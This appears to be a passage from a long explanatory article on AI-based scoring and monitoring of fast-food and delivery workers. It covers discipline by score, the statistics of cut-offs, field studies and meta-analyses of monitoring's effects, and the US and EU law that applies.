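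The coaching argument is reasonable up to a point. If two people work the same shift and one sells three times as much over several months, the other can probably learn something. But coaching can only teach a skill, and a worker who is taking orders, packing bags and handling payments at once may already know how to suggest a dessert but not have time to do it. Bianchi was also enthusiastic about the "gamification" that had come from the scores, which goes beyond coaching because it makes selling a contest between workers.

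The recordings could help settle the matter if owners used them to examine the restaurant as well as its staff. In one listening study that MacLennan describes, workers apologized unprompted dozens of times over hundreds of orders because an order was hard to hear, a promotion confused the customer, or a menu board was out of date, which only a manager can fix. An owner could also record how many people were on shift with every score and compare the same worker's scores with four colleagues and with six. If the score rises whenever the crew is larger, the owner should change the rota before coaching the worker.

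## Using a score to reward, discipline or dismiss

Riley is a system that rates restaurant workers on how often they offer customers extras. Managers use the scores to find out who needs more training, according to AfroTech's *Fast Food Chains Utilize AI to Track Workers’ Productivity*. The scores also determine who gets a cash bonus.

A manager has at least six options and can combine them.

| Use of the score | What speaks for it | Evidence from fast food |
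|---|---|---|
| Private coaching | It can correct a habit without embarrassing anyone, and a wrong flag does little harm | CalAmp describes it for Drivosity drivers who score 80 or below |
| Leaderboard | It costs little, and some people enjoy competing | Drivosity sells it, and Kearney's store has one |
| Cash bonus | Workers share the money that better work brings in | Riley's scorecards |
| Better or worse shifts | The strongest workers are there at the busiest times | QSR Web mentions scheduling but names no restaurant that does this |
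| Written warning | The worker learns of the problem while there is time to fix it | Kearney's store |
| Lockout | It takes a dangerous driver off the road at once | Kearney's store |

Shift changes are the hardest consequence of a score to challenge. Managers change rotas every week for many reasons and rarely explain them, so a worker who loses Friday nights, and the tips that come with them, may not know that a score was the cause. A written warning is more unpleasant to receive, but the worker knows about it and can dispute it. If it is easier to score well on good shifts, giving those shifts to high scorers can also keep the same workers at the top of the ranking.

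### Coaching in private

Netradyne, which makes the dashboard cameras used by the Domino's franchisee RPM Pizza, describes a system that relies mainly on coaching. The camera alerts the driver as soon as it detects something risky, and the driver can later review the recorded events in an app and follow recommendations. RPM Pizza's target of 850 out of 1,000 applies to the whole fleet, which had reached 973 by the end of April. Netradyne's page doesn't mention write-ups or lockouts, but a vendor would be unlikely to advertise them.

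RPM Pizza and Netradyne are developing a dashboard for store televisions that will include score rankings, which could make drivers' scores less private. They are also introducing "self-coaching", which requires drivers to review their events before they start a shift or complete their next delivery. Netradyne says this reduces the need for managers to step in. That saves time, but it also removes a manager who might have listened to the driver's side. The requirement also effectively locks drivers out of work for a few minutes while they watch the video.

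Debbie, one of the satisfied drivers on Drivosity's website, gets a score after every run. This quick feedback is useful because a driver who sees a low score within minutes can usually remember what happened. If the score came at the end of the week, after dozens of deliveries, they probably couldn't.

### Leaderboards, badges and prizes

Drivosity argues that "friendly competition" motivates drivers to improve. Stores can run contests on HustleTime as well as on driving, according to Waite. The company also gives safe drivers a badge, which thousands have earned, according to the press release *Drivosity celebrates 5 years of driver recognition, announces next-gen certified excellence program* (Telematics Wire, 2025). A badge with a fixed standard is kinder than a ranking because every driver can earn it. Drivosity planned to add several levels in 2026 and to reward efficiency as well as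 safety, which would give drivers another reason to hurry.

Some restaurants rank teams instead. *ZOOM Nitro Gamification*, from the drive-through timer maker HME, advertises contests between restaurants, with a pizza party or gift cards for the winners. In one suggested contest, the restaurant that serves the most cars at lunch wins. The restaurant on the busiest road would have a large advantage, so HME lets owners group similar restaurants. It also offers a badge for the most improved restaurant. This favours a restaurant that has just had an unlucky month, because its results are likely to improve even if the team works no differently.

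Team rankings spare individuals some embarrassment, although a crew that misses out on the pizza may well blame its slowest member.

Displaying individual scores publicly has gone wrong before. In 2008, Disneyland's hotels in Anaheim, California, put up an electronic leaderboard that tracked laundry staff with traffic-light colours. A red light meant a worker was behind management's goals, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. Some workers called it the "electronic whip". For the people at the bottom, a leaderboard is a reprimand in front of their colleagues, even though managers may think of it as a game. A store could keep most of the fun by displaying only the top few names and telling everyone else their score in private.

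### Corrin Kearney's account

Kearney's account of discipline by score is still the fullest public one. Kearney told Waite that "Drivosity can effectively fire people." At their Domino's in North Texas, the whole crew can see the scores, and a driver who stays below 85 gets written up and eventually loses access to the Domino's system.

As a driver captain, Kearney has to write up colleagues despite doubting the scores. They say losing points for an emergency stop or a quick merge forces drivers to choose between their score and their safety, which Kearney called "infuriating."

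By Kearney's own account, people make several of the decisions. Somebody set the minimum at 85, and managers and captains issue the write-ups, so the store could treat its drivers differently without changing the software. But if a captain has to write up a colleague whatever the explanation, the captain's judgement adds nothing, and Kearney's remark about Drivosity is close to the truth. This also wastes the captain's knowledge, since a captain drives the same roads and is probably the best person in the building to recognise a wrong flag.

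In a Glassdoor review titled *Fun people, but poor scheduling and management practices*, an anonymous Domino's driver in the UK describes having "some trouble" over bad metrics. The driver says the metrics were bad because the store logged food as ready and handed over while it was still in the oven. This is one worker's account of one store, and similar accounts are scarce. Anyone can post an anonymous review, and this one doesn't name the tracking system or mention a lockout, but it describes a believable way for a kitchen's mistake to end up on a driver's record.

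A driver at a store with a cut-off should ask how many write-ups lead to a lockout, whether a manager or the software imposes it, and who can reverse it. The driver should also ask whether the cut-off applies to one trip, one shift or a longer period, because that determines how much the outcome depends on luck.

### What chance does at a cut-off

Imagine a driver whose trips average 88 over a whole year. This is the driver's true average, and it is 3 points above the cut-off of 85. Single trips vary with the traffic, the lights and what other people on the road do. Suppose their standard deviation, which measures how far a typical trip is from the average, is 8. Roughly two trips in three would then score between 80 and 96. (Both figures are invented, but a store could calculate its own from its trip records.)

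A manager reviews the driver's average over 10 trips. This average varies less than single-trip scores because good and bad trips partly cancel out. Its standard deviation is the single-trip standard deviation of 8 points divided by the square root of the number of trips. The square root of 10 is about 3.2, so the 10-trip average will typically be within about 2.5 points of 88.

The driver gets a write-up if the average is more than 3 points too low, which is about 1.2 times the typical variation of 2.5. Averages tend to follow a bell-shaped curve called the normal distribution, where about 12% of results are at least that far below the middle. So this driver will fail about one review in eight, despite meeting the store's standard over the year.

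Repeated reviews make a write-up much more likely. The chance of passing one weekly review is 88%, but the chance of passing 12 in a row is about 22% (0.88¹²). That leaves a 78% chance of at least one write-up in three months.

If the manager waits until there are 40 trips to average, the typical variation falls to about 1.3 points. The driver would then fail a review only if bad luck lowered the average by 2.4 times that amount, which has about a 1% chance of happening. The chance of at least one failure in 12 reviews falls to about 10%.

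| Trips in each review | Chance of failing one review | Chance of at least one failure in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 93% |
| 10 | 12% | 78% |
| 40 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Delivery companies differ widely in how much evidence they collect first. Curri's *Driver Score and Badges* says the company applies every element of its driver score after five deliveries. *My Stats Explained*, a help page for employed drivers who use a delivery app, says most of its statistics cover a driver's latest 100 orders. The percentages in the table don't apply directly to these companies, because they measure things like punctuality, but 100 orders are a much safer basis for a decision than five. A store should count trips instead of weeks, because a busy pizza driver could reach 40 trips in three or four shifts, while a part-timer who works one evening a week might need a month.

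The cut-off matters just as much. With a cut-off of 80, the figure in CalAmp's description, the same driver would have only about a 1% chance of failing any of 12 reviews, even with 10 trips in each. A store could also wait for two low reviews in a row before acting. With a cut-off of 85 and 10 trips a review, that would lower the driver's chance of a write-up over 12 weeks from 78% to about 13%. A worse driver, with a true average of 82, would still have a nearly 80% chance of failing both of the first two reviews.

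Leaderboards exaggerate luck in the same way. If ten drivers all had a true average of 88 and the screen showed each driver's average over 10 trips, the top and bottom scores would typically be about 8 points apart.

All of this assumes that luck on one trip is unrelated to luck on the next. In a week of ice or roadworks, many trips go badly together, and chance plays a larger part than the table suggests. Counting more trips also doesn't correct for a difficult regular route, because the route lowers the driver's true average.

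### Amazon's delivery drivers

Amazon provides a longer record of what happens when scores affect pay. Small contractors employ the drivers who deliver many of its parcels, and most of its vehicles have Netradyne cameras, the brand RPM Pizza uses. Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) drew on interviews with six drivers and the owner of one contractor. Drivers said the cameras flagged them for looking in a side mirror or for following too closely when another car had cut in front of them. A driver in Oklahoma said that most wrong flags concerned stop signs, and that the camera sometimes misidentified yield signs as stop signs. The software may have improved since 2021.

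At that time, Amazon put each driver in a weekly tier from "fantastic" to "poor" and combined the drivers' results into a scorecard for the contractor. According to one owner, a "fantastic" rating was worth an extra 15 cents a parcel. On 20,000 parcels a week, that comes to $3,000. Amazon still gave the top rating to contractors with up to five following-distance events per 100 trips, so a contractor could get some wrong flags and still earn it. But one contractor told its drivers that they would lose their bonus for a single event of any kind. Under that rule, a careful driver who worked five shifts a week would lose the bonus in almost a quarter of weeks if the camera wrongly flagged them on one shift in 20.

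Amazon told Vice that employees manually review every appealed event. The contractor's owner called the process futile because there were so many events, each took time to review, and Amazon rarely overturned one. Both statements could be true, since reviewing every appeal doesn't help much if hardly anyone has time to file one.

Amazon drivers may now have better access to the evidence behind flagged events. One driver told Vice that Amazon didn't respond to requests for the images. But in Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), the former driver C. R. Calabria writes that the driver, the contractor and Amazon all receive the video of an alleged infraction.

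Like franchisees, Amazon's contractors employ workers whose treatment is influenced by a larger company. Eidelson (2026), in *Amazon’s DSP model faces scrutiny due to workers' rights concerns*, reported from confidential company records that Amazon shows each contractor which of its drivers Amazon rates worst. Amazon says the contractors decide whom they hire and how they run their businesses. Even with that formal freedom, a contractor can feel strong pressure to dismiss its lowest-rated driver.

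Amazon deals more directly with the independent drivers in its Flex programme, who deliver parcels in their own time. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* summarises a Bloomberg report in which some of them said that Amazon's automated system had rated them unfairly and ended their work without warning. They had 10 days to appeal, but even a driver who won would have lost income in the meantime.

### What a sound review involves

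A restaurant should review a low score before penalising anyone. If a driver's record looks dangerous, for example because it shows repeated heavy speeding, the manager can give the driver indoor work until the review is over.

The worker needs to see the events behind the score. For a DriveScore, that means the time and place of each event, the type of fault, and the speed before and after. Then a driver can explain that the hard stop at 7:42 was for a child on a bicycle. It helps if drivers note the time and place of any emergency stop as soon as they have parked. For a score based on speech, the worker needs a short clip or a transcript. If the company has deleted the recording, it shouldn't base a warning on the score.

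The person who hears a worker's explanation needs the authority to remove an event from the record and recalculate the score, not just pass complaints to the vendor. A captain like Kearney could do this well if the store allowed it. A manager whose bonus depends on the store's average would be a poor choice, because removing a driver's faults would also raise the manager's pay.

A manager needs enough time to check the events behind the scores. If a store has 20 drivers who each make 40 trips a week, and the software records one event for every two trips, there will be 400 events a week. Checking them all at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours, which no manager has. Checking only the two drivers below the cut-off, with 40 events each, would take under three hours. That is still a lot, but it is reasonable when somebody could lose their job.

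The store should record each correction and the reason for it. After a few months, it may find that drivers keep winning appeals about the same junction. It should then exclude that junction from every driver's score, including the scores of drivers who never appealed. The store can also use the record to check the reviewers. If they never overturn anything, the system may be very accurate, but more likely they aren't looking properly or workers have given up appealing.

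An employer who only reviews individual cases will miss a fault that has a small effect on each worker in a group, such as the penalty for an accent that Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC warned about. To find it, the employer has to compare how often different groups fall below the cut-off, such as workers with different first languages or drivers who cover different parts of town. This is nearly impossible in one store, because if only five workers grew up speaking another language, a single low score moves their failure rate from 0% to 20%. A franchisee with 100 stores can combine the figures. Workers should be free to decline to provide personal details, and their managers shouldn't see the answers.

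Employers' own advisers recommend some of this. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How to Implement Driver Scorecards*, the logistics executive Jeffery Benore says businesses have to use accurate data and be open about how they use the metrics. The guide also suggests allowing for conditions such as weather and traffic. The advice is sensible, but a manager can follow all of it and still ignore a driver who says the score is wrong.

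### What workers and unions have won or demanded

Organised resistance to scoring is easier to find at Amazon and in warehouses than in fast food. *When Bossware Manages Workers* (2025) is a policy agenda from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' rights group. It calls for extra protections where employers use "bossware", meaning software that monitors or manages workers, for discipline and pay. It makes sense to be strictest about these uses, because they are where a mistaken score does the most damage. NELP says that warehouse workers, delivery drivers and app-based workers, including people who deliver food, have "begun to win protections".

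In Rhode Island, for example, the Teamsters union helped get a Warehouse Worker Protection Act passed in the summer of 2026. In September, drivers at Amazon's largest delivery station in the state announced that they had joined the union and demanded that Amazon bargain with them. *Amazon delivery drivers demand Teamsters recognition at DRI1 facility* (Ahlquist, 2026) reprints the union's press release, in which the driver Fred German complains of low pay, ignored safety concerns and a company that says "we don't even work for them". The demand may not lead to an agreement, and German's complaints don't mention scores. But a union contract could set a minimum number of trips for a review, or give drivers a right to see the recording.

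Fast-food workers who want such terms would face the same question of whom to bargain with. A franchisee's employees could negotiate over the cut-off and the write-ups if the franchisee sets them, but they might be unable to change the formula, which belongs to the vendor.

Some contractors have objected too. In 2021, two delivery companies in Portland ended their contracts with Amazon, and their lawyer said the Netradyne cameras were one of the ways Amazon exerted unreasonable control over them.

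Workers without a union or a working appeal process have found their own ways to resist. *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026) reports that Amazon warehouse managers combine contests for "swag bucks" with discipline for workers they consider slow, and that drivers are now fighting back against monitoring on the road. Drivers told Vice that they covered the cameras with stickers, and several said they had started stopping twice at each stop sign, once for the camera and once where they could see the traffic. A franchisee who finds stickers on the cameras should treat them as a complaint about the scores and check a sample of the flags before disciplining anyone.

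## Testing whether scoring improves the work

A fair review protects workers from mistaken scores, but it doesn't show whether scoring improves the work. The public claims for fast-food systems don't show this either, because Drivosity's accident figures and the 3% sales rise at five Dairy Queens both lack a comparison with similar restaurants. A franchisee with several dozen restaurants could make that comparison, and researchers have made similar ones in a few related workplaces.

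### Choosing the outcome first

Before turning on a scoring system, the franchisee should write down what it wants to improve and how it will measure the change. A drive-through might track sales per order or complaints per 1,000 orders, while a delivery operation might track insurance claims or injuries. Staff turnover is worth tracking with any system, because training replacements takes time and money.

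Writing down the outcome before the test prevents the franchisee from picking a flattering one later. If the franchisee checks 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to improve.

A test of scoring should measure an outcome other than the score. Workers who know that the software counts "thank you" will say it more often, so the score will rise whether or not customers notice. The average can also rise without anyone working differently. If eight workers score 90 and two score 60, the average is 84. If the two low scorers quit and their colleagues cover the shifts, it rises to 90.

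A system can improve what it measures while making something more important worse. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours, but more likely to crash. A haulage company that checked only driving hours would have concluded that the system worked.

### Starting in some restaurants before others

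Few franchisees could install a new scoring system in every restaurant on the same day, so they can compare the restaurants that have it with those still waiting. A franchisee can sort its restaurants into similar pairs and toss a coin to decide which of each pair starts first. If managers volunteer instead, the keenest will probably start early, and their restaurants might have improved anyway.

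After six months, the franchisee compares the change in the early restaurants with the change in those still waiting, a method economists call difference in differences. Here is an invented example with a friendliness score.

| | Before | After six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness score, early restaurants | 62 | 84 | +22 points |
| Satisfied customers, early restaurants | 71% | 74% | +3 points |
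| Satisfied customers, waiting restaurants | 70% | 73% | +3 points |

Satisfaction rose just as much where nobody had a score, perhaps because of a new menu or shorter queues, so the estimated effect of scoring on satisfaction is 3 minus 3, or zero. A manager who saw only the first two rows would miss this and conclude that friendlier staff had pleased the customers. Staff learned to say the phrases, but customers either didn't notice or cared more about something else.

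Workers must not choose who gets the customer survey, because they may invite only cheerful customers. The till should select orders at random instead.

The number of restaurants limits what a test can detect. Suppose sales growth at a single restaurant typically differs from the average by 5 percentage points. The franchisee would need about 44 restaurants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3% gain, or about eight in each to detect a 7% gain. A drop in injuries is harder to detect. Suppose each group has 20 restaurants and would normally have 20 injuries during the test. If the system prevents a quarter of the injuries in one group, the difference between the groups is five injuries, but chance alone typically moves that difference by about six. A small franchisee would have to pool its figures with those of other franchisees or measure a more common outcome, such as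 complaints.

If the early restaurants get a score and weekly coaching while the waiting restaurants get neither, an improvement could come entirely from the coaching. A franchisee can coach people without buying software, so a better test gives both groups the same coaching and only the early restaurants the score.

### Theft-monitoring software in 392 restaurants

The most detailed field study of monitoring in restaurants, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), examined theft at 392 casual-dining restaurants, which offer table service at mid-range prices. The restaurants belonged to five chains in 38 US states. At various dates between 2010 and 2012, they all adopted Restaurant Guard, a program from the till supplier NCR that searches sales records for signs of stealing. In the most common trick, a waiter takes payment for a drink, moves the drink on the system to another table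 that has ordered the same thing, and pockets the difference. The software sent managers a weekly report naming suspected waiters.

NCR's installation team set its own schedule, so a restaurant's start date had little to do with its revenue or level of theft. The researchers could therefore use restaurants still waiting for the software as a comparison group. NCR also ran the software on older records, which identified likely thefts from before any manager could see the software's findings.

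Detected theft fell by about $23 a week per restaurant, or 22%. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, and drink sales rose by 10.5%. Tips, which averaged 14.8% of the bill, rose by about 0.3 percentage points. The researchers also repeated the analysis 60 times with randomly shuffled start dates. At most one or two of the false schedules produced a statistically significant effect for any outcome, and those effects were much smaller than the real ones.

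Pierce and colleagues suggest that waiters who could no longer steal safely put more effort into selling and service, because tips were their other source of extra income. Most of the change came from people who already worked there. Managers rarely seem to have fired anyone, partly because they would have had to replace so many. Managers may also have spent more time on the food and service because they no longer had to look for theft themselves.

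The 7% figure probably overstates how much harder people worked. For waiters already on the staff, sales rose by about $2 per hour. A typical restaurant had 15 or 16 waiters in a week, and workers averaged 22 hours each, so the restaurant took in roughly $128 per waiter-hour. An extra $2 is less than 2% of that. Waiters with no record of detected theft also worked about two more hours a week after the software arrived, which may account for much of the rest of the increase.

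The study also offers some evidence about leaderboards, because the supplier introduced weekly rankings of waiters, on ten measures, at the same time as the theft reports. To separate the two effects, Pierce and colleagues looked at bartenders, who were monitored for theft but not ranked, and found similar improvements. Managers also said in interviews that they rarely used the rankings. The rankings therefore probably added little, though they were sent to managers in a report rather than displayed on a wall screen.

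The results apply only partly to AI scoring. Waiters in these restaurants earned more in tips when they sold more, as pizza drivers do but most drive-through staff don't. A restaurant that pays bonuses for upselling creates a similar incentive. The software also looked for deliberate theft, and NCR set it to miss many thefts rather than accuse an honest waiter. By contrast, a driving score that deducts points for every emergency stop penalizes some careful drivers in order to catch careless ones.

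### Coaching call-centre staff with software that scores speech

Call-centre software is a closer match for a drive-through headset, because it analyses what workers say. In *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (2025), Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues studied 147 agents at a large financial company in Western Europe, who took almost 188,000 calls in 2023. All but the most experienced agents had one-to-one sessions with a trainer about every two weeks. The trainer used to choose three calls to discuss, but trainers and agents often found those calls unrepresentative.

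The company then gave trainers software that analysed every call. The software recorded how long the agent spoke or kept the customer on hold, identified the topic, and marked filler words such as "um" and hedges such as "maybe". Trainers decided what to share with agents, who never saw the data directly.

Two teams started using the software in May and two more in July, while a fifth waited until November, after the study had ended. The phone system assigned calls at random, so no agent was systematically given easier customers. The comparison included agents who were already getting ordinary coaching, so the study tested what the software added to that coaching.

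The average time to handle a call fell by about 60 seconds, or 9%. Agents with less than four months in the job improved by 17% and the others by 7%. New agents mostly reduced hold times, while experienced ones used fewer filler words and hedges. The average number of calls per day didn't change, because it depends on how many customers call.

Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, even though faster calls could have meant worse service. The increase was only marginally significant, and customers rated just 7% of calls, so this is decent evidence that the coaching didn't annoy customers but only weak evidence that they liked it.

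There were only five teams, so an unrelated event in one of them could have affected the result. The comparison group also contained many veterans who had little left to learn. Fouarge and colleagues repeated the analysis without those veterans and got similar results.

A fast-food restaurant would struggle to copy the coaching. Coaching 25 workers for 45 minutes each would take a trainer almost 19 hours every two weeks. A drive-through order also leaves less to improve than a call that lasts more than eight minutes and may concern a pension or a death. But fast-food restaurants are always training new people, and new agents gained the most. Scoring speech to coach recent hires is the best-supported place for a franchisee to start.

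*The Invisible Eye?* gives some further support from call centres. In one of its two field studies, call quality was better when less time passed between assessments. This is a correlation, and managers who assess people often may also be better in other ways.

### Salespeople who did worse when watched

Average performance can improve even when the best workers do worse. *Is IT That You Can't Learn, Or You Won't Learn?* (Lu, Bellos and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese supplier of baby products whose salespeople visit shops. In 2019 the company gave the salespeople phones and told them that the phones tracked their visits by GPS. A technical glitch delayed the phones for some of them, which created an accidental comparison group.

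The tracked salespeople visited more shops and stayed longer, and their sales rose by about 4.75% on average, according to George Mason University's *Are salespeople more effective when they’re being monitored?* (2025). But sales by the top performers fell. Their extra visits took them away from a routine that worked and towards less profitable shops. Brad Greenwood, one of the researchers, said that high performers "try to guess what they think you want them to do".

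A drive-through worker has far less freedom than a travelling salesperson, so the loss might be smaller. But it could still happen with upselling. Someone who sells a lot by suggesting dessert only when it suits the order may start suggesting it to everyone because the software counts offers.

A franchisee can check for this by looking separately at the workers who sold the most before the system arrived. It has to compare them with the top sellers in restaurants still waiting for the system, because regression to the mean is likely to lower both groups' sales.

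### What the pooled studies find

Studies of single companies can mislead, since companies that let researchers in may be better run than most. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining the results of many studies. In 2022, the management researcher Daniel Ravid and colleagues published one covering more than 23,000 people, in laboratories and in workplaces such as call centres, offices and police patrols. According to Scientific American, they found no correlation between monitoring and performance. Both subtle and obvious monitoring tended to increase stress.

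Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 estimates from 70 samples in a separate meta-analysis of job satisfaction, stress, performance and counterproductive behaviour. One of its authors, Cornelius König, later reviewed the wider research in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024) and concluded that the overall effect on performance "appears neutral". Monitored workers report slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to their jobs. These works draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

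Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.1 small. A correlation of that size would account for only 1% of the differences in strain between workers, though a few people could still suffer badly.

Monitoring could improve work in some places even if its average effect is neutral. König suggests that monitoring may have opposing effects that cancel out, which statisticians call suppression. Suppose feedback helps a worker notice a skipped greeting, which improves their service by 3 points, but the strain of being watched makes it 3 points worse. The total effect is zero, but service would improve if the employer kept the feedback and reduced the strain.

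The meta-analyses' findings can serve as a starting assumption for fast food, but they cover many kinds of monitoring, and much of the research predates software that can interpret speech. Vendors should have to show why their scoring systems would do better than the average result, and the call-centre study is an example of how to do that.

### Getting used to being watched

König attributes the lack of improvement to habituation, which he described to Scientific American as a drift back to old routines. He pointed to growing evidence that even police body cameras don't significantly change how officers or the public behave over the long term.

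Early results are unreliable if the gains from scoring fade. Suppose a friendliness score raises customer satisfaction by 6 points in the first month, and the gain halves every month. The average gain over a three-month trial would be 3.5 points. By the sixth month, the gain would be about 0.2 points, but the subscription would cost the same.

The effects in the restaurant and call-centre studies did not fade so quickly. The weekly reduction in detected theft grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although the extra revenue shrank somewhat. Pierce and colleagues warn that not every restaurant had a third month in the data, so part of the change may reflect a different mix of restaurants. At the call centre, the time saved per call grew from about 60 to about 120 seconds over several months, according to a simpler version of the analysis.

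A likely reason is that the waiters still wanted tips and knew their manager got a report every week, and the agents still met their trainers. Workers may start ignoring a leaderboard much sooner if nobody talks about it. Neither study followed people for years, so a franchisee should run its own test for at least six months and look at each month separately.

### What monitored workers report

In July 2024, Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,273 workers, in a sample designed to represent the US workforce, for *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024). About 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring by their employer. Cameras were more common (45%) than productivity tracking (37%) or location tracking (27%). The rate was above average in retail. The survey grouped restaurants with travel and lodging, so it doesn't give a figure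 for fast food.

Black workers (82%) and Hispanic workers (73%) reported monitoring more often than white workers (65%), which reflects the jobs and industries they work in. All these figures depend on what workers notice. Some may not know that software tracks them, and others may wrongly assume that a camera feeds such software.

Franchising seems to be one reason for monitoring in fast food. In a newsletter, the Shift Project (2024), a Harvard research group that surveys service workers, described a paper in which Jeremy Mopsick and Daniel Schneider found that franchising increases monitoring. They combined workers' answers about surveillance with the disclosure documents that chains produce for franchisees. A chain that doesn't employ the staff may want another way to check that they follow its standards.

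Hertel-Fernandez also found that workers under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety and more pressure to work faster than they thought was healthy or safe. They reported more injuries too, especially ones that needed medical care or time off. Hertel-Fernandez still found these differences after adjusting for worker and workplace characteristics. In a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, those who felt watched reported more stress and less autonomy.

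These are correlations, and the monitoring may not have caused the harm. Suppose busy and quiet kitchens employ equal numbers of workers, and 12% of workers in busy kitchens and 6% in quiet ones get hurt each year, whether or not anybody monitors them. If employers monitor 80% of the workers in busy kitchens and 40% in quiet ones, the injury rate will be 10% among monitored workers and 7.5% among the rest. The rate is a third higher among monitored workers even though monitoring injured nobody. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only if the survey asked how busy the kitchen was. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because anxious workers may pay more attention to the cameras.

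The same problem arises on a larger scale in Amazon's warehouses. UC Riverside's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Amazon heavily monitors productivity in its warehouses and that their injury rates are nearly double the US warehouse average. But injury rates are also higher in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its others, and neither comparison separates the effect of monitoring from the effects of the robots or the pace of work.

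The evidence that monitoring causes stress is stronger than the evidence that it causes injuries. Ravid's meta-analysis includes laboratory experiments, where researchers can decide who gets monitored. The evidence on injuries above consists of surveys and comparisons between workplaces. Pressure to hurry is a plausible cause of injuries, but nobody has yet isolated its effect in fast food.

### Whether people leave

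In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), workers in several fields, including food and drink service, said that surveillance stressed them and made them less productive. They described complaining to one another, disguising what they were doing, deliberately working slowly and, in some cases, quitting. UC Riverside quotes Luis, who left an Amazon warehouse after constant tracking and "just couldn't deal with being [treated like] a robot".

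Such accounts explain why a person might leave, but they can't show how many more people leave because of monitoring. The theft study tracked actual departures and found that overall turnover barely changed after the software arrived. Waiters with a record of detected theft became more likely to leave. The others became less likely to leave, perhaps because they got more hours or thought the restaurant had become fairer. This is encouraging for employers, but it depends on the software identifying the right people. If a score wrongly marks down good workers, they may leave instead.

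In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Schneider described a study of how workplace technology affects whether older workers in shops and food service intend to stay in their jobs. The study examined sales technology such as self-checkout, as well as speed tracking and surveillance, and found no evidence that the sales technology encouraged workers to stay. Intentions only roughly predict departures, since many people who want to leave can't find a better job. A franchisee already has a record of actual departures in its payroll and should include them in any test.

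### What seems to change the result

The purpose of monitoring appears to matter. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, monitoring used to discipline workers or discourage them from speaking up was much more strongly linked to worse health or well-being than monitoring used to protect their safety or help them improve, which had no apparent link. However, the survey relied on workers' own views of the purpose, and people who are happy at work may judge their employer's motives more kindly.

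The field studies are consistent with this, although none of them directly compared coaching with punishment. The call centre used its data for coaching. In the restaurants, most managers avoided confronting the waiters in the reports, because an accusation could cause resentment. Instead, they let word of the software spread or announced it to everyone, and theft still fell. The waiters knew their manager could identify them, so the threat of punishment may have mattered even though managers rarely carried it out.

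A franchisee that already uses write-ups could test this without exposing anyone to a harsher system. It could replace write-ups with coaching in half of its restaurants, chosen at random, and compare accidents, complaints and staff departures between the two groups. It should still be able to take a dangerous driver off the road in either group.

Explaining the system also helps. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the 2022 work, found that employers who monitor more openly and less invasively can expect better attitudes from workers. Better attitudes aren't the same as better performance, but a 2024 study of remote freelancers on Upwork suggests that explanations can affect output too. When top performers were allowed to turn off their monitoring software without being told why, their productivity dropped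 by nearly 20%. It didn't drop when they learned that they had earned the privilege through good work. The researchers concluded that money might be better spent on good managers than on monitoring.

In a 2026 Jobs for the Future survey cited by UC Riverside, 56% of workers said their employer had not consulted them about how it uses AI tools in their work. Consulting workers would improve the test of scoring, because a driver could point out before it starts that one store's car park floods every winter.

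There is less evidence on whether to give feedback to individuals or to teams. The call-centre agents got theirs individually and in private, while the restaurant managers had individual reports but mostly addressed the whole staff. Neither study compared the two approaches. Individual feedback is more useful for learning, because a team score of 80 doesn't show who forgets the greeting. A team score is less threatening, and it gives colleagues a reason to help each other instead of competing. A franchisee could try team scores in half of its restaurants and private individual feedback in the other half. If satisfaction and turnover are the same in both, the team score is the better choice, because the company can keep less information about each person.

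## Keeping a scoring system within the law

Keeping less information about each person also lowers an employer's legal risk, because most of the relevant laws cover data about individuals and decisions about them. New York City has a dismissal law specifically for fast-food workers. Elsewhere, employers mostly have to work out how general rules on recording, privacy, discrimination and dismissal apply to a headset or a roof sign. Several of the newest rules haven't taken effect yet.

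| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York City's just-cause law for fast food | In force since July 2021 |
| European Union ban on inferring emotions at work | In force since February 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3773, on AI in employment | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 1883, on AI that infers emotions | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Final; start 1 January 2027 |
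| Colorado SB 26-189, on automated decisions | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947, on discipline and dismissal | Signed; starts 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 7, an earlier version of SB 947 | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| New York SB 185 and the Massachusetts FAIR Act | Bills, still under consideration in June 2026 |

Only the first three measures are in force. The two pending bills, which UC Riverside describes, would go further than most of the laws above them. New York's would directly restrict electronic monitoring, and Massachusetts's would require employers to negotiate with unions over monitoring.

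An invented example can show how the rules differ from place to place. Four franchisees, in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York City and Paris, use the same headset. It records drive-through orders and counts friendly phrases, as Burger King's Patty has done, but it also gives each worker a monthly score. A worker who scores below 70 gets a written warning, and a worker who gets three warnings within a year is dismissed.

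### Recording the order

Federal law and New York law allow a recording if one participant in the conversation consents. The worker taking the order is a participant, so the New York franchisee can rely on the worker's consent. California and Illinois require everyone's consent, but only for conversations that a participant reasonably expects to be private. Illinois bans only secret recording of those conversations.

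An order shouted at a speaker post within earshot of the next car probably isn't private, but a remark to a colleague between orders may be. California lets a person claim $5,000 for each illegal recording. A sign at the speaker post, a signed consent form for staff and a microphone that switches off between cars would remove most of this risk.

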